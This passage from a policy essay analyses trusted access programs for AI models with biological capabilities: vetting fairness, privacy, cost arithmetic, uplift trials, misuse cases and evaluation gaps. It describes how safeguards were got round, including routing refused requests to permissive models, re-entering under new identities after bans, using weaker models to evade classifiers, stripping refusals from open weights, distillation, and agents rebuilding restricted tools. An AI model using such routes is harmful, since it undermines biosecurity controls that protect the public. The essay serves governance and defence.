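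For the riskiest models, they suggest that the government could vet individuals as well. The US already does this for researchers who handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, under the Federal Select Agent Program. Institutions register and control daily access, while the Department of Justice carries out a security risk assessment of each person. The assessment could uncover a criminal record or a false identity, but it would reveal less about someone with a clean record who later decides to cause harm.

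### Applicants at a disadvantage

Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy often favour users at established, well-resourced institutions over those at newer, poorer and less traditional organisations, particularly in the Global South. A professor at a famous university can show reviewers a recognisable email address, a long list of publications and grant documents from a university office. A capable scientist at a two-year-old institute may have none of these, and a reviewer abroad may never have heard of the institute.

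The criteria in *Know Your Scientist* could add to the problem because they count federal funding, which most institutions outside the US cannot offer, as a sign of oversight. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people without an affiliation to have independent access to tools that could design pandemic agents, but they would let institutions sponsor independent researchers and visiting scholars. The sponsor would vet the person and take responsibility for supervising them. Feldman and colleagues also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a possible sign of risk, which seems unfair because the institution may have refused for lack of staff or to avoid liability.

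OpenAI's insider controls could also be difficult for small organisations. Naming someone to watch for insider threats is routine for a drug company, but in a group of four people, that person may have to monitor their own use.

Nationality has been a stricter barrier. GPT-Rosalind was open only to US customers for its first five months, and Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations. Starting in one country can make vetting easier, since the developer knows the institutions and can work with one government. But it excludes qualified scientists elsewhere, including those working where outbreaks occur.

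One of Carter and Butchello's experts wanted a person to evaluate applications, because automated checks may reject anyone with an unusual background. Others called for flexible criteria, and the verification table does offer several ways to meet most requirements, often including a reasonable explanation. This flexibility weakens security, because an explanation is easier to invent than a record of publications. A developer could limit the risk by first giving applicants who rely on an explanation API access, then considering them for access to the weights after a period of monitored use.

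Cost can keep out scientists who pass every check. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who host their tools with suitable controls, and one participant in their project wanted free or low-cost access for all legitimate users.

The companies have begun to reduce the cost for some scientists. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, from October 2026, introduced sponsored access for eligible laboratories at US universities. Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists around the world. Applicants must lead a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution, and once registered they can add members of their laboratory. These rules exclude independent researchers and small companies. The offer made Claude cheaper for biologists, but Anthropic kept its restrictions on biology for subscribers.

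### Privacy and paperwork

Supervising scientists requires keeping records of what they ask, and those records can contain unpublished results, patent plans or patient information. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some customers would prefer it to keep nothing, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention among the subjects of customer feedback the company had tried to address.

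Anthropic is preparing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which prompts and responses would stay on the customer's systems and Anthropic's automated monitoring would check them for misuse there. Until it is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

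Shorter retention protects confidential research but makes slow misuse harder to investigate. If a suspicious pattern emerges over six months, a host that has deleted everything older than 30 days can't read the early requests. The long-term monitoring that Feldman and colleagues propose would require hosts to keep at least the flagged activity for longer. Their shared exclusion lists would also pass damaging information about people between companies. Some participants in Carter and Butchello's project raised the possibility of linking monitoring to law enforcement. Researchers would then have good reason to ask who can see their records and how they can correct a mistake.

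The paperwork may be modest for a researcher who needs one tool. Feldman and colleagues compare it with the approvals that scientists already obtain for grants and experiments, and expect most people to work without interruption after a single request. The institution may have more work, since OpenAI's terms require it to keep its application up to date, oversee its users and report problems within a day. A laboratory that uses several restricted models may have to repeat the process with each developer.

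Vetting also burdens the developers of specialised tools, especially in universities. Many of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that simple registration would reduce risk without troubling users much. But a small academic group may struggle to maintain even a registration system after the student who built the tool leaves. Checks for level 3 and 4 tools need trained people and continuing funds. Carter and Butchello therefore recommend shared platforms that would host many tools and vet users for the developers. This could also make decisions more consistent.

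## Judging whether a program reduces risk

A trusted access program succeeds if it reduces the number of capable attackers who get help they could not have got elsewhere. Rejecting an applicant does not reduce risk if that person could never have used the help or can get the same help from another model. A developer cannot measure success by counting applicants and refusals, because those counts do not show how many attacks would have happened without the program.

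Developers could count how many people or organisations apply for biological access, how many are refused, and how many approved users go on to misuse it, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published these figures. The closest published information on outcomes is Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, in which none of the biology cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. This is only weak evidence about vetting, because the report covers activity up to August, the month in which Anthropic announced that it had enrolled its first life scientists.

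### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply to a program and five of them mean harm. The developer can use a standard check, which stops 80% of attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of everyone else, or a stricter one, which stops 95% and wrongly rejects 20%.

| | Standard check | Stricter check | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped, on average | 4 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
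| Legitimate researchers turned away | About 500 | About 2,000 | About 1,500 |
| Researchers turned away per attacker stopped | About 125 | About 420 | About 2,000 |

The stricter check rejects about 2,000 more researchers for each additional attacker it stops. Even under the standard check, fewer than 1% of the people rejected are attackers, so a rejection is very weak evidence that someone is an attacker.

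The value of the stricter check depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose each wrongful rejection costs society $10,000 in delayed research. The stricter check then costs about $15 million more, which is justified only if each additional attacker it stops would have caused at least $20 million of harm on average. If a successful attack would cost $1 trillion, this threshold is equivalent to a 1 in 50,000 chance that giving an attacker access to the model would lead to a successful attack. Nobody can measure such a small probability, and an expert who estimates it at 1 in 10,000 would choose the stricter check over the objection of one who estimates it at 1 in a million.

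The table leaves out attackers who never apply because they would have to give their names, so it understates the benefit of having any check. It also treats admission as final, although a developer that offers only API access can still catch an attacker after approval. Monitoring that caught half of the attackers admitted would greatly reduce the risk that remains after the standard check, without turning away more researchers. But the attackers who pass are probably those with the best credentials, who may also be the most capable, so stopping four attackers out of five could reduce the danger by much less than 80%.

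### Novices

In August 2026 RAND, a US policy research organisation, published a report that sorts possible attackers into six profiles. These range from an individual or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biology capabilities nearly match those of the US (ScholarPeer, *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue*, 2026). The report considers only attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. It proposes nine strategies, and *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes them as managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks. Trusted access programs mainly manage access to information.

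RAND thinks cutting off information and materials may be enough to stop a lone attacker with little training. Vetting suits this case, since a novice usually has no laboratory or institution to name on an application. But the benefit of vetting also depends on how much the model would have helped the novice.

Most public trials of uplift test desk work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer coding tasks. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports that people with modest scientific backgrounds have done significantly stronger work in controlled uplift trials. Trials of desk work can show that a model helps someone plan, but not that the person could carry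 out the plan in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and they had to choose their own materials.

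Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The models often gave them the wrong genetic sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

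Restricting the models in the trial would probably have withheld little useful help from a novice working alone. But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. The models also date from mid-2025, about a year before the more capable Fable 5. Developers need a similar trial of current models to know how much help their programs withhold from novices today.

### Trained insiders

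*AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work* reports the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange's view that AI most improves the chances of success for people with intermediate expertise, who have enough skill to use its advice but still have much to learn. These people are also more likely than novices to pass vetting.

Few people with biological training seem to want to cause harm. The US produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out. The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, remain the deadliest such attack in modern US history. This record is a reason to expect that very few of a program's applicants will be attackers, and that the program will wrongly reject many people for each attacker it stops. The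 anthrax case is also a reason to doubt that checking credentials is enough. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him, and an AI developer checking his employer and publications would have found nothing wrong.

Combining information may improve the chance of catching an insider. RAND suggests that AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies pool their warning signs, because together they may see a pattern in what looks like noise to each of them alone. For example, an unusual series of questions to a model is more concerning if the same person has just placed an unusual order for DNA.

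### States and the scientists who work for them

RAND doubts that access controls can stop most state programs or well-funded groups. States are easier to deter because they have more to lose from being identified, while ideological groups are hard to deter but fairly easy to disrupt. In a separate essay, *Newly created viruses are a warning*, the RAND report's lead author, Steph Guerra (2026), argues that governments can discourage an attack if they can trace an engineered virus to its source and have shown that they can contain outbreaks quickly. A trusted access program does little to help governments trace viruses or contain outbreaks.

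The five biology cases in Anthropic's September report show how hard it is to judge scientists in state programs. All involved working scientists in regions where Anthropic does not offer its services. One, working in what Anthropic called "a credible institutional context", spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. Another used Claude to draft a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. Two more worked on venoms and toxins in state-supported programs with stated medical aims. Vetting usually treats such affiliations and projects as reassuring.

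Anthropic did not allege harmful intent and had only indirect evidence of the researchers' purposes. The chikungunya proposal described earlier seemed to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in progress reports, which could conceal weapons work or protect unpublished results.

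Scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A researcher in such a program could answer every question on an access form honestly, supply a real project plan and have a supervisor confirm it. Credentials are evidence of an applicant's skills and employment, but they reveal much less about what the employer wants.

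Excluding whole institutions would avoid relying on individual scientists' accounts of their work, but it would mostly block harmless research. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential.

Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programs for trusted users. The cases support its argument that classifiers are not enough. Its classifier allowed the toxin research by design, and a broader one would have blocked drug research too. But the cases do not show that vetting would have correctly identified which of these scientists to trust. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers' accounts for breaking its regional rules. If the same people had worked in a country that Anthropic serves,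 their credentials might well have got them into a trusted access program.

An access program can still provide useful information about states. Anthropic noted that researchers inadvertently disclose information that helps defenders understand foreign programs, and it shared findings from the chikungunya case with governments and other AI companies. This benefit requires records of what users ask, and a state that knew about the monitoring would have good reason to use another model.

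### Whether the restricted help is scarce

In the chikungunya case, the platform the researchers used took requests that Claude would refuse and sent them to more permissive models from other developers. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days using new identities. Refusals and bans did not end the work, but the operator probably would not have gone to the trouble of regaining access if the other models had been as good as Claude for every task.

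The bird flu case is better evidence that restrictions reduce the help people get. Anthropic's classifiers blocked the riskiest work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these provided mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and substantially less uplift than a stronger model would have. This is the developer's own estimate and concerns a classifier rather than a vetting program, but a vetting program needs to have the same kind of effect.

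Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, make that effect harder to achieve. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, refused very few of SecureBio's restricted prompts, and users can retrain such a model to remove its remaining refusals. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data gives protection that lasts after release. But the Frontier Model Forum warned in its July 2026 brief on AI agents that further training might restore some of the removed knowledge, and that frontier models could help people with that training.

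Guerra wants controls on the data itself, especially laboratory results on how viruses behave, because an AI model could use them to design new viruses. Pharmaceutical companies already keep much of their data private, so the greater concern is open data from universities and research institutes. Guerra would still fund large new datasets for medicine but reserve the most dangerous parts for legitimate scientists.

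Even when a model's weights are private, its capabilities can spread through distillation, in which a developer trains another model on its answers. Anthropic's research found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological capabilities even if the copied conversations contain little biology. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic reported large covert distillation campaigns against its public models but had seen no attempts against the restricted Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. Restricting a model may therefore slow copying by competitors as well as misuse by individuals.

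AI agents could weaken restrictions on specialised tools in a similar way. The Frontier Model Forum expects that agents may increasingly be able to reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers, public datasets and open-source software, or find an unrestricted tool that does the same job. It wants developers to test whether an agent can rebuild a restricted tool from open information. Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues found in *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (2026) that safeguards built into biological tools are ineffective against today's agents. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that host companies look for warning signs across all of an agent's actions, including the code it runs and the data it opens, because individual requests may not look suspicious.

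Some capabilities are scarce for reasons unrelated to access rules. In August 2026, *Science* published an experiment that used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Guerra notes that finding designs that worked took elite scientists, excellent equipment and hundreds of attempted designs, and that AI models cannot yet design viruses that infect humans. For now, laboratory skill may be a bigger obstacle to such work than access to a model.

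### The value of delay

Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argued against relying on restriction in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of building a model with a given capability falls quickly, so many others will later be able to build what only a few companies can today. Preventing this indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive control over computing and software. Toner would rather use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to prepare society for it.

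This is a strong objection to trusted access as a permanent barrier, but it does not rule out a program meant to buy time. A company that gives vaccine developers its best model before the public can get anything comparable is using the buffer much as Toner recommends. Guerra also accepts that access controls are not foolproof, since some attackers can jailbreak a model and others do not need one, but defends them as a source of friction to combine with mandatory screening of DNA orders, early detection of outbreaks and a fast response.

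The benefit of combining defences depends on whether the same people can get past all of them. If access controls stopped half of all attackers and DNA screening stopped half of the rest, a quarter would remain. But an expert who doesn't need an AI model may also be able to work without ordering DNA, and the two defences together would do little to stop that attacker. Combined defences should work best against people with limited skills, who would find each one harder to get around.

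Delay also helps more if someone uses the time to build other defenses. RAND estimates that the hardest of its nine strategies would take more than four years to build, and says that several would be weaker if the US acted alone. If open-weight models catch up with a restricted capability within a year, the program will have provided less than a quarter of the time needed for that strategy. It could still allow time for quicker measures, such as DNA screening rules or a new vaccine that a vetted laboratory developed with the restricted model.

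### Evaluating the version that approved users get

Much of the uncertainty about these programs comes from a lack of testing. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, found that companies' evaluations of biological risk have focused largely on the standard public version of a model. Companies evaluate trusted access programs less consistently, even though these programs can change the risk substantially.

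OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has looser safeguards than the public GPT-5.5. Testing how often the public model refuses sophisticated biology questions therefore shows almost nothing about what a dishonest employee at an approved company could get from GPT-Rosalind. Evaluators would have to test GPT-Rosalind with the safeguards and permissions that approved users have. They could also submit false applications, or act as an approved user whose work gradually departs from the declared project, and record how long the developer takes to notice.

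The EU AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce biological risks from general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can do so, but leaves them considerable discretion over what to test and what to tell the regulator, the EU AI Office. Evaluating trusted access deployments is the first of GovAI's five priorities. The others include processes for monitoring models after release and reporting incidents, evidence on how well safeguards withstand attempts at misuse, and a standard format for reporting uplift, which would let the Office compare companies whose methods and baselines now differ. GovAI says companies can use its recommendations to meet the Code's general requirements, though some recommendations depend on the Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.
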